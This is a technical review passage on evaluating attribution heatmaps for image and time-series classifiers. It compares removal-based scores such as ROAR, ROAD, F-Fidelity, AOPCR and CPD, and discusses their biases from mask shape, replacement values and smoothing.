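The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The right side consists of the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, the information in the mask itself, and a correction for any information the mask would add to the damaged image. The left-or-right task has two equally likely classes, so it involves 1 bit. After the object is removed, the remaining pixels add 0 bits, the mask contains 1 bit, and the correction is 0 because the mask is visible in the image. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even without the object.

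Rong and colleagues then measured the leak on CIFAR-10. For one attribution method, a network trained on the masks alone reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They remedy this by filling the holes so that a network can't easily find them. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where removed pixels touch, the program solves for their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. The table gives rank correlations over eight attribution methods, where 1 means that two evaluations rank the methods identically.

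| Evaluations compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and about 65 minutes with ROAR. ROAD also tests the original network, which avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different one.

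The higher correlations show that ROAD is more consistent, but its rankings could still be wrong, because two removal orders can agree when they share a bias. Rong and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement may be undesirable, since some methods may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

### The advantage of blurry heatmaps

The linear fill has its own bias. It can nearly restore a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole eye or wing. Removing pixels therefore destroys more information when a heatmap concentrates them in a few solid regions than when it scatters the same number across the image.

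Song, Cha and Seo found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) that ROAR also favors solid regions. They ran it on CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, with two kinds of removal that did not depend on the network. One erased random pixels, and the other erased a single random rectangle of the same area. With half the image erased, retrained networks were 71% accurate after pixel removal and 28% accurate after rectangle removal. With 90% erased, the figures were 62% and 5%.

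They then applied mild smoothing to the heatmaps from several attribution methods. In 81 comparisons across three datasets, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. A filter that replaces each value with the largest one nearby improved them 74 and 76 times, respectively. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own heatmaps raised their ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM's.

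This may explain part of the original ROAR result. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image. The shape of their masks, as well as finding the right pixels, may have helped these two methods score best.

Song and colleagues also argue that a blur with no access to the network can't add information about the network, so a better score after blurring doesn't show that the heatmap has become more informative. This is correct, but it doesn't rule out that blurring repairs a noisy heatmap. Reversing a heatmap that ranks every pixel backwards adds no information either, yet it turns the worst ranking into the best. The comparison of random pixels with random rectangles is more convincing, because neither contained a meaningful ranking to repair. Song and colleagues suggest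 reporting how rough each heatmap is along with its score, so that readers can see when smoothness might explain the result. They don't recommend abandoning ROAR or ROAD.

### Consistency from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether the scores are statistically reliable, meaning consistent. Consistency is necessary for a score to be right, but not sufficient. They used methods from psychological testing and treated the ranking of attribution methods on each image as one examiner's ranking.

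They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and scored four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images, along with an edge detector that ignores the network. The scores were AOPC in both removal orders, and the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the effect of removing that pixel alone. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

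which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value for any score was 0.48, which means that images disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which was easy to rank consistently, the highest value was 0.37.

The average rankings also depended on the removal order. SHAP and gradient-times-input ranked at the top when the most relevant pixels were removed first. They fell to the bottom when the least relevant pixels were removed first, and the edge detector was then among the best. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this to the replacement value. An edge detector ranks large areas of flat colour as least relevant, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little information that the network uses.

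Low agreement between images doesn't by itself prove that a score is bad. If one method really were better on frogs and another on ships, an ideal score would rank them differently from image to image. The effect of the replacement value is harder to justify. For the same heatmaps, AOPC with the mean colour and AOPC with random colours had correlations of only 0.57 to 0.77 across images, although both replacements were meant only to erase a pixel. Tomsett and colleagues tested a single model and say that their results show what can go wrong, not how often it does. They recommend that users repeat the checks on their own data. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later used the same kinds of reliability test.

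Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, address the replacement value and the removal order together. Replacements range from a simple mean to inpainting, in which software fills the hole with plausible content. The paper combines the two removal orders in one measure and reports consistent rankings across 40 replacement strategies. This is probably because comparing the two orders cancels much of the damage common to both, as in Samek and colleagues' ABPC. However, the combined measure no longer separates dependence from sufficiency.

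### Sparsity and calibration

Gomez and colleagues were more concerned that deletion and insertion ignore the size of the attribution values. They stretched the values of one heatmap to produce versions ranging from a broad highlighted area to a few bright spots. People would interpret these versions differently, but all had the same deletion and insertion scores.

They propose three extra measures. One is sparsity, the highest value in a heatmap divided by the average value, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. For the four-point series, the attribution (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0) and has a sparsity of 2. The attribution (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1) has a sparsity of 3.2 because it is more concentrated. Sparsity is calculated from the heatmap alone, without the model's output, so it doesn't measure faithfulness.

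The other two measures concern calibration, meaning that a pixel with twice the attribution should have twice the effect. Deletion correlation is the correlation between each attribution value and the drop in the score at the step that removes it. Insertion correlation does the same for the rises during insertion. In the four-point example, with zeros as the replacement, they give:

| Attribution | Sparsity | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
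|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0, 0.1) | 3.2 | −0.56 | 1 |

The second attribution is perfectly calibrated for insertion but misleading for deletion, so the disagreement between the two tests also appears in these measures. Correlation is also a loose test of calibration, because adding 5 to every attribution value leaves the correlation unchanged even though the values are no longer proportional to the effects.

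On CUB-200, Gomez and colleagues scored six kinds of heatmap from a ResNet-50 and the built-in attention maps of five other networks. Deletion correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.57, with RISE the highest. Insertion correlations were all between −0.12 and 0.04, so the size of an attribution was almost uncorrelated with the effect of restoring that region. One possible reason is that a network needs to see several parts of a bird to recognise the species, so the parts ranked most important, which are restored first, have little effect when they are added.

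Gomez and colleagues overstate the novelty of calibration when they call it a previously unstudied property, since sensitivity-n and the single-pixel correlation that Tomsett and colleagues tested both compare attribution values with changes in the output. The new measures differ mainly in that changes to the image accumulate from step to step. They also use the same masked and blurred images as deletion and insertion, so they have the same off-distribution problem, as Gomez and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody had yet tested whether better calibration or sparsity helps users.

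### SHAPE and optimising for a score

In *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024) tried to discredit deletion and insertion by building SHAPE, an attribution method that scores well on both but makes no sense to people. SHAPE randomly masks the image 6,000 times, leaving about 10% of it visible each time. Each pixel's score is the average drop in the class probability over the masks that hide it. The resulting maps are often scattered splotches.

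| Method | ResNet50 insertion | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet101 insertion | ResNet101 deletion | VGG16 insertion | VGG16 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.684 | 0.223 | 0.687 | 0.174 | 0.614 | 0.118 |
| RISE | 0.769 | 0.091 | 0.788 | 0.150 | 0.755 | 0.099 |
| SHAPE | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.844 | 0.088 | 0.731 | 0.101 |

SHAPE beat Grad-CAM in all six columns and beat RISE in three. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that SHAPE's results on both scores are misleading, and that evaluation needs human judgement until researchers find scores that agree with it.

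That conclusion confuses plausibility with faithfulness. A network may well respond to splotches, and a heatmap that accurately shows this is faithful even if nobody can make sense of it. SHAPE's values do measure how the network responds to masked images.

SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than the study suggests. RISE gives each pixel the average class probability R over the masks that leave it visible. Let p be the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible, and E the average probability over all masks. The average over masks that hide the pixel is then (E − p·R)/(1 − p), so

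SHAPE = f(x) − E/(1 − p) + R·p/(1 − p).

Only R varies from pixel to pixel. If SHAPE and RISE use the same masks, there are enough of them, and the drops keep their sign, the two methods rank the pixels identically and must get the same deletion and insertion scores. Differences between their maps come from the mask settings and sampling error. It would therefore be odd to accept RISE but dismiss SHAPE as adversarial.

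The study is more useful as a warning about optimising for a score. Like RISE, SHAPE measures the effects of blacking out parts of an image, as the deletion test does, so its good scores mostly reflect that similarity.

Optimising the deletion score directly would be worse. A program could search for the pixel order with the best score, much as Edin and colleagues do to find the limits of AOPC for text, and it could choose pixels whose removal happens to confuse the network. Something similar may happen by accident with Integrated Gradients. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that used inpainting to fill in the removed pixels, found that Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop, which then stalled. The review connects this to adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network, and reports no such effect for occlusion or layer-wise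 relevance propagation.

Evaluators can manipulate results by tuning the test's settings as well as the heatmap. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) treats tuning the settings as an attack on the evaluation and shows that innocent-looking changes can greatly alter the results across several datasets, models and attribution methods. As a defence, it proposes ranking methods over many settings instead of one.

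### Heatmaps made worse on purpose

When evaluators can't know which of two real heatmaps is better, they can damage a single heatmap instead. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) made six versions of an attribution by adding increasing amounts of random noise, from none to pure noise. A sound score should rank them in that order.

They used this test to support a new score, also called F-Fidelity, which replaces retraining with fine-tuning. The evaluator fine-tunes the original network on images with a random share of pixels missing, up to a limit β. To score a heatmap, the evaluator removes a random selection of its top-ranked pixels, up to the same limit, and records the drop in accuracy. For example, if an image has 1,000 pixels and β is 10%, the evaluator tests the top 400 pixels by removing at most 100 of them at a time. The evaluator uses the same fine-tuned network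 for every attribution method. Its training masks don't depend on any heatmap, so the network can't learn to infer the class from the masks' shape.

The table gives the rank correlation between the true order of the six versions and the order each score produced when removing top-ranked pixels. The signs are set so that 1 means the two orders match and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. R-Fidelity is an earlier score that removes random selections without fine-tuning.

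| Heatmap and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the versions almost exactly backwards, with the noisiest first. Mask-shape leakage could cause this, because an intact Grad-CAM mask outlines the object and noise breaks up the outline. Song and colleagues found the opposite, an advantage for smooth heatmaps, although their results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. Which bias is stronger seems to depend on the heatmap and the dataset. F-Fidelity did best in this case, with a correlation of 0.60, but it still put several of the six versions out of order.

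The test is also fairly easy, because telling a heatmap from a noisier copy of itself is much easier than choosing between two good methods. When the top-ranked pixels were kept instead of removed, all four scores had perfect correlations in every row, even plain removal and ROAR, which have known faults. F-Fidelity also tests a modified network, though a less modified one than ROAR does. Its fine-tuning masks scatter holes over the whole image, while its test masks concentrate them in the top-ranked region, so the damaged images may still differ from the ones the network was trained on.

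Zheng and colleagues ran the same test on time series, and the pattern reversed on one dataset of boiler sensor readings. Every score ranked the versions almost perfectly when it removed the top-ranked values. When it kept them, the correlations were 0.22 for plain removal, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for R-Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity. A score that passes on photographs therefore needs to be tested again on time series.

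For images, the debate has moved from whether plain pixel removal is flawed to which fix does the least harm, and no fix is clearly best. A published ranking of attribution methods deserves little confidence unless it holds when the replacement value, removal order and heatmap smoothness are changed.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of artificial birds from which an evaluator can remove a beak or a wing and get a clean picture of the bird without it. This avoids grey holes and blurred patches, but only for networks trained on cartoon birds. Evaluators can't redraw real images, such as a hospital's chest scans, in the same way.

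## Rebuilding deletion and insertion for time series

Blacking out a pixel is a crude but widely understood way to remove it. A time series has no equivalent of black, and its values get much of their meaning from their neighbours. To compute a deletion or insertion score for a series, an evaluator must decide whether to remove single points or segments, whether to remove them from every channel, what to replace them with, and whether to record the model's probability or its accuracy. Researchers have decided differently, and their choices affect which attribution methods look good.

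### Points, segments and channels

Removing one point at a time is closest to the original pixel test, but it can miss the importance of neighbouring points that carry redundant information, such as points 2 and 3 in the four-point example. Removing those two points together as a segment avoids this.

Segments create a different problem, because the evaluator has to choose their length. If a spike lasts one step and each segment lasts ten, the test can't distinguish an attribution that highlights the spike from one that highlights a flat stretch in the same segment. Removing segments may also favor attributions that cluster in one place, much as ROAR and ROAD favor smooth heatmaps on images.

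When a series has several channels, the evaluator must also decide whether to remove a time point from all of them or only some. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) uses heart recordings with 12 channels and 450 time points, or 5,400 values each. Removing 10% of these values could erase 45 time points from all 12 channels, or one entire channel and a small part of another. The first would erase a short event completely, while the second would leave it visible in at least ten channels. Wei and colleagues rank each value separately, so the attribution determines which kind of removal occurs. *TimeREISE*, which adapts RISE to time series, also treats channels separately, so its random masks can hide the start of one channel and the second half of another.

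### What to put in the gap

The replacement value can matter more than the attribution. In the four-point example, x = (1, 2, 2, 1) and f(x) = 0.1·x1 + 0.4·max(x2, x3) + 0.1·x4. The table shows how much f falls when an evaluator replaces two neighbouring points. A negative number means f rises.

| Replacement | Drop for points 2 and 3 | Drop for points 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.80 | 0.10 |
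| Inverse (series maximum minus the value) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Random noise with mean 0 and variance 1 (average drop) | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Mean of the whole series | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Mean of the segment | 0 | −0.05 |
| Segment in reverse order | 0 | −0.10 |

The model depends heavily on points 2 and 3, but averaging or reversing them has no effect because both have the value 2. Averaging also leaves a long plateau unchanged, and reversal leaves a symmetrical peak unchanged. Reversal changes only the order of the values, so it tests whether the model uses the order within the segment, not whether it uses the segment at all.

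Replacing values with zero removes more, but zero isn't neutral. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) found this while building the classifiers in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*. Convolutional networks usually pad both ends of a series with zeros so that their filters have values to process there. These zeros acted as a false signal and biased the models towards the start and end of the series. Repeating the first and last values instead reduced the bias.

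### Ten datasets and a random control

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, compared four replacements on real data. They used one heartbeat dataset and nine datasets from the UCR archive, including engine noise, household electricity use, pedestrian counts and earthquake records. On each dataset, they trained a small convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (RNN), which reads the series step by step. If the paper that introduced the dataset had its own architecture, they also trained that model, which was based on ResNet, a deeper convolutional design.

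The test works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every test series with saliency, LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME or SHAP.
2. Select the time points whose attribution exceeds a threshold, such as the 90th percentile for that series.
3. Change the series at those points. "Zero" and "inverse" change each selected point. "Swap" reverses a short segment that starts there, and "mean" replaces the segment with its average.
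4. Measure the model's accuracy on the changed test set.
5. Repeat with random attributions that select the same number of points.

If the attribution method works, the accuracies should satisfy

accuracy(original) ≥ accuracy(random change) > accuracy(relevant change).

The second inequality is the important one, because any change to a series may lower accuracy. The table gives the CNN's drop in accuracy, divided by its accuracy on intact series and averaged over the datasets.

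| CNN | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Inverting the points that DeepLIFT selected caused a drop of 0.45, but inverting random points caused the same drop, so this result doesn't show that DeepLIFT found important points. Replacing points with the mean caused a drop of 0.39 for DeepLIFT's points and only 0.10 for random ones. Inversion is probably so destructive because it turns ordinary values into extreme ones. In a series with typical values near 0 and a maximum of 3, inverting an ordinary point creates a spike of about 3. Such spikes throughout a series are likely to make a model fail, wherever they are.

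The replacement value also changes how the methods compare. With zeros, saliency beat the random control by 0.07 and LRP beat it by 0.27. With the mean, the margins were 0.24 and 0.31, so saliency went from barely better than random to almost as good as LRP.

Three model types and five attribution methods give 15 comparisons with the random control for each replacement. Changing the relevant points did no more damage than changing random ones in nine of the 15 comparisons with the inverse, five with zeros, three with swapping and two with the mean. Schlegel and colleagues likewise conclude that their two segment-based changes show the expected order more clearly. This doesn't establish that those changes are more accurate, since a gentle replacement does little harm at random points. However, that smaller effect makes a good attribution easier to distinguish from the random control.

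SHAP was the only method that beat the control in all 12 combinations of model and replacement, which supports the paper's conclusion that it works for every model type. However, its margin on the CNN with the inverse replacement was only 0.01, and the averages have no measure of spread. LIME did badly throughout, which the paper attributes to the large number of time points. DeepLIFT scored 0.00 on the RNN with all four replacements, although random changes caused drops of up to 0.23. It may have returned attributions with no values above the threshold, in which case the test would have changed nothing.

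### Probability or accuracy

Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips. In a two-class problem, a fall in the correct class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves accuracy unchanged, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 makes a correct prediction wrong. Accuracy also describes a whole test set, so, like ROAR, it can't score the attribution for a single series.

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) also object in *TIMING* that accuracy depends on the true labels, which shifts the focus of the test from the model to the data. Suppose a model misclassifies a heartbeat because of an electrical disturbance, and the attribution correctly highlights the disturbance. Removing it may correct the prediction and raise the accuracy, so the method would be penalized for a faithful attribution. Most later designs avoid this by recording the probability or logit of the predicted class.

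### AOPCR and the subtraction of random orders

Early and colleagues needed a score for MILLET, a family of classifiers that produce their own attributions. A MILLET network makes a class prediction at every time point and averages these predictions, usually with weights, to classify the whole series. Each point's weighted prediction serves as its attribution.

Their score is called AOPCR, for "area over the perturbation curve to random". It starts from AOPC, the average drop in score over a deletion test, and subtracts the result for random orders:

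AOPCR = AOPC(attribution order) − AOPC(random order), averaged over three random orders.

An AOPCR of 0 means the attribution does no better than chance, and a negative value means it does worse. AOPCR subtracts the random control's score, whereas Schlegel and colleagues reported it on a separate line. To save computation, Early and colleagues remove points in blocks of 5% of the series and stop at 50%, which takes ten runs of the model. Each block contains the next points in the ranking, which need not be adjacent in time.

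AOPCR also drops points instead of replacing them. The MILLET networks can classify the shortened series because they average over however many points they receive, and each remaining point keeps the encoding of its original position. This avoids choosing a replacement value, but the shortened series can still contain jumps that the original did not. For example, dropping the middle three points of (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) leaves (0, 4), and convolutional filters that combine neighbouring values will respond to the jump.

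Early and colleagues first tested the score on WebTraffic, an artificial dataset in which each series represents a week of website visits at ten-minute intervals. They compared MILLET with SHAP and with class activation mapping (CAM), which uses a network's final weights to score each time point. For SHAP and MILLET, the table shows the best version for each of three network designs.

| AOPCR on WebTraffic | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime |
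|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 12.8 | 21.0 | 12.5 |
| SHAP | 2.0 | −0.04 | −4.0 |
| MILLET | 14.5 | 24.9 | 13.2 |

SHAP's poor results are probably due more to its computing budget than to Shapley values. Early and colleagues ran the model on 500 random combinations of time points per series, but each series has 1,008 points, and a regression can't determine 1,008 separate effects from 500 measurements. Versions of SHAP that group points into segments have far fewer effects to estimate, but Early and colleagues left them out because these versions give coarser attributions than MILLET. The choice between points and segments therefore affects the quality of an attribution as well as how it is tested.

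On 85 UCR datasets, Early and colleagues report an average AOPCR of 6.00 for MILLET and 5.71 for CAM. The 6.00 comes from choosing the best of four MILLET versions for each network design after seeing the results. The best single version scored 5.76, only 0.05 above CAM. MILLET's advantage was larger when they used individual networks instead of ensembles of five: the best single version scored 5.98 and CAM scored 5.42.

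Even that comparison is unreliable, because CAM and MILLET were explaining different networks. An average drop of 24.9 can't be a drop in probability, so the score must be computed from logits, whose scale varies between networks. If one network's logits are twice another's, its AOPCR is also doubled, even when the rankings are identical. Subtracting the random-order curve doesn't correct this, because that curve doubles too. AOPCR is much better suited to comparing attributions of the same network, such as those from SHAP and MILLET's own.

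### Training the model on damaged series

None of these replacements guarantees that the model was trained on anything like the altered series. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) address this in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* by adding randomly perturbed series to the training data, so that the classifier has already been trained on perturbed inputs when the evaluator starts removing points.

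The scheme of Turbé and colleagues, unlike ROAR, tests the same network that produced the attributions. F-Fidelity later applied a similar idea by fine-tuning an existing network.

The method requires control over training, so a hospital that has bought a finished heartbeat classifier can't use it without changing the classifier. The random damage used in training may also differ from the damage in the test, because attributions often select points that lie close together. And a network that has learned to cope with gaps may rely on more of the series, so its deletion curve may fall slowly even when the attribution is right. The score would still describe the new network correctly, but the training would have changed the behavior being explained.

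Wei and colleagues use the scores that Turbé and colleagues developed. They take only the points with positive attributions, replace the top k% of them with random noise of mean 0 and variance 1, and record the normalised drop

(S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X),

where S is the score for the predicted class and X̄ is the corrupted series. Repeating this for increasing k gives a curve, and a larger area under it means that the attribution found the most relevant points. They also corrupt the lowest-ranked positive points first, which should produce a small area. A second score combines the two:

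F1 = A_top · (1 − A_bottom) / (A_top + 1 − A_bottom).

This is the harmonic mean of A_top and 1 − A_bottom without the usual factor of 2, so attributions score higher when they do well at both ends of the ranking.

The noise has a realistic average and spread if the series has been standardised, but it is far too jagged. A standardised sine wave with five cycles in 500 steps changes by at most about 0.09 per step, while successive noise values differ by 1.13 on average. In Wei and colleagues' artificial dataset, the class depends on the frequencies of two short bursts. Noise contains high frequencies, so it may add evidence for the high-frequency class as well as remove evidence, just as flipping pixels could turn a 3 into an 8.

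The main concern is that an average can hide failures. On the artificial data, corrupting the top 15% of the points selected by DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, lowered the score by an average of 0.66. The drop was large for some series, where the selected points clustered in the informative bursts, but the score barely changed for others, where the points were scattered over the whole series. A doctor who knew only the average could not tell which kind of attribution they were looking at.

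A good attribution can still produce a small drop, because some series lie so far from the boundary between classes that corrupting a few points barely changes the prediction. To examine this, Wei and colleagues retrained a network so that its probabilities reflected the distance from the boundary. The drops became more consistent, and the ranking of the attribution methods stayed the same.

One proposal is to plot the full distribution of drops and summarise it with two numbers. Skewness should be strongly negative, meaning most drops are large and a few are small. Kurtosis, which is high when most values lie close together with a few far away, should be large. Kurtosis is a poor measure of quality by itself, because it is also high when a method fails consistently. On the artificial data with added noise, KernelSHAP had the worst average drops of six methods on every network, yet it had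 the best kurtosis score on the convolutional and recurrent networks because nearly all its drops were close to zero.

Both summaries also compare methods at the same k, a percentage of the points each method marks as positive. If one method marks 200 points and another marks 400, corrupting the top 15% changes 30 points for the first and 60 for the second, so the method that marks more points has an advantage.

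Wei and colleagues ran the tests on 20 public datasets with three kinds of network. DeepSHAP did best on convolutional networks, and a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling did best on recurrent networks and transformers. KernelSHAP came last on every dataset. Five years earlier, Schlegel and colleagues had found SHAP the most reliable method in their test, but its variants performed so differently here that "SHAP" is too broad a label for a recommendation. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* still calls it difficult to choose the best method for a given dataset.

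### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues point out that when many points are removed at once, their effects can cancel out. Suppose that removing points 1, 2, 3 and 4 changes the predicted probability by −0.3, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.05, and that these effects add up. An attribution that ranks the points by the size of their effects puts 1 and 2 at the top. Removing both leaves the probability unchanged, so the attribution appears worthless. Removing 3 and 4 lowers the probability by 0.15, so a bad attribution that puts them at the top looks better.

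Their solution is to remove points one at a time and add up the changes without letting them cancel. The cumulative prediction difference is

CPD = Σ ‖F(xk) − F(xk+1)‖₁, summing over k = 0, …, K−1.

Here xk is the series after removing the k points with the largest absolute attributions, F is the list of all class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds the absolute changes in them. A higher CPD is better. With two classes, each change counts twice, so the good attribution in the example has a CPD of 2 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.2 and the bad one has a CPD of 2 × (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.3. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) is the same sum, but the points with the smallest absolute attributions are removed first, and a lower score is better.

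The choice of measure made a large difference on MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive-care records from which the model predicted whether a patient would die. Extrmask and ContraLSP are recent methods that learn which parts of a series to hide. TIMING is Jang and colleagues' own method, a version of Integrated Gradients that leaves randomly chosen segments at their original values while it scales the others down to zero.

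| Method | Predictions unchanged after removing 20% (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher) | CPD, K = 50 (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.234 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.127 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.001 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.004 | 0.366 |

Comprehensiveness, the drop in the predicted probability when the top-ranked points are removed, makes Integrated Gradients look useless and Extrmask look excellent, while CPD puts Integrated Gradients well ahead. Jang and colleagues explain that the two mask-learning methods tend to give zero importance to points that count against the prediction. Removing the points these methods rank highest therefore moves the output in one direction, but removing some of the points they score at zero can also change it a lot.

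Much of the reversal comes from how the evaluator sorts the attributions. When Jang and colleagues sorted Integrated Gradients by signed value and removed the top 10%, only 85.5% of predictions stayed the same, the best result of any method in that comparison. With sorting by absolute value, 97.4% stayed the same. The two sorting orders seem to suit different questions, though Jang and colleagues see the gap as proof that the older measure is flawed. A patient's relatives may ask which readings led the model to predict death, and signed sorting suits that question. An engineer who wants to know which readings can move the output in either direction should prefer absolute values and CPD.

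CPD also has weaknesses. It adds up the size of every change in the model's output, so changes in opposite directions don't cancel out. In a two-class model, a probability that goes from 0.9 to 0.5, back to 0.9 and then to 0.5 gives a CPD of 2.4, while one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 gives 1.8. If the output fluctuates on half-erased series, every fluctuation adds to the score. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative points can inflate CPD, and ask users not to exploit signs in this way.

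When the output only falls, the drops add up to the total drop, so CPD depends on which points are among the first K but not on their order. The four-point example shows how much K matters. Using absolute changes in f, CPD after two removals is 0.8 for the deletion order 2, 3, 1, 4 and 0.1 for the order 2, 1, 4, 3, but after all four removals it is 1 for both.

TIMING had or tied for the highest CPD on all six real datasets, but its lead varied with the dataset and the replacement. On boiler sensor data with zeros, it scored 1.58 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.75. On MIMIC-III with K = 50, it led by 0.366 to 0.342 with zeros but only by 0.177 to 0.172 with averages, a lead smaller than the standard errors of 0.011. TIMING and Integrated Gradients both use zero as their baseline, so a test that inserts zeros suits them. On two UCR datasets, every method scored the same with zeros as with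 averages, so running both versions added no evidence. Those series presumably already had an average of zero.

### How far the altered series drift

The usual objection to all these tests is that altered series are off-distribution. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how far off they are. They kept the part of each series that an attribution marked as important and filled the rest with zeros, averages, random draws from the dataset or values from a neural network trained for the purpose. This resembles an early stage of an insertion test. A deletion test removes the important part instead, so its altered series could be off-distribution by a different amount.

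They compared the altered series with the original ones using two main measures. Kernel density estimation (KDE) fits a smooth probability density to the real series and gives the log-likelihood of each altered series under it, so a higher value means a more typical series. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between the altered and real series as groups, and 0 means no detected difference. The table covers four artificial datasets, and each cell gives KDE followed by MMD.

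| Dataset | Zero | Mean | Random draws | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | −36.7 / 0.077 | −36.5 / 0.078 | −53.9 / 0.024 | −28.8 / 0.016 |
| SeqComb-UV | −90.1 / 0.167 | −83.0 / 0.111 | −100.1 / 0.009 | −57.9 / 0.078 |
| SeqComb-MV | −257.0 / 0.248 | −230.3 / 0.074 | −260.2 / 0.026 | −191.3 / 0.014 |
| LowVar | −432.0 / 0.105 | −429.3 / 0.095 | −474.5 / 0.104 | −426.4 / 0.073 |

Averages were usually somewhat closer to real data than zeros were. Random draws had the worst KDE on all four datasets but a much better MMD than zeros or averages on three. This is probably because each random series has realistic values in an unrealistic order, while the series as a group have about the right average and spread. The classifier processes one series at a time, so KDE seems more relevant here, although neither measure shows how the classifier responds.

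A small change in the replacement can greatly change the results. Zheng and colleagues also removed the top 10% of points on real datasets and measured how well the classifier still performed. On brain recordings from an epilepsy dataset, removing random points left performance at 0.94 whether they were replaced with zeros or averages. Removing the points chosen by three attribution methods left it between 0.82 and 0.85 with averages, but between 0.36 and 0.45 with zeros. The replacement affected the damage done by random points in Schlegel and colleagues' test, but here it affected only the damage done by selected points. Getting the same result for random points under different replacements therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice of replacement is harmless. The method with the best mean score also changed with the replacement on three of the five datasets, though some of the gaps were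 smaller than the standard errors.

Generated values had the best KDE on all four datasets and the best MMD on three, partly because Zheng and colleagues trained the generator to stay close to a reference distribution. They also trained it to preserve the classifier's prediction for the original series. This is a serious problem in an insertion test, because the generated values may themselves supply the evidence for the class. A poor attribution could then score well because the generator had restored what the attribution missed. A generator for evaluation should learn from the data alone, without being trained to reproduce the classifier's output.

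## All four scores together on real time series

An evaluator can compute infidelity and max-sensitivity by adding a little noise to a time series, without deciding how to represent missing values, as deletion and insertion require. The evaluator still has to choose the noise, and the usual settings come from images. In the studies that report all four scores on real series, infidelity in particular may have depended more on the networks than on the attributions.

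### What counts as a small change

Adding independent noise at every time point makes a smooth heart trace jagged. If the noise is small, infidelity mostly measures how close an attribution is to the gradient. If it is large, the score depends on how the model handles jitter. Neither case shows how the model would respond to a missing heartbeat. Removing whole segments would show this, but the evaluator would again need a replacement value.

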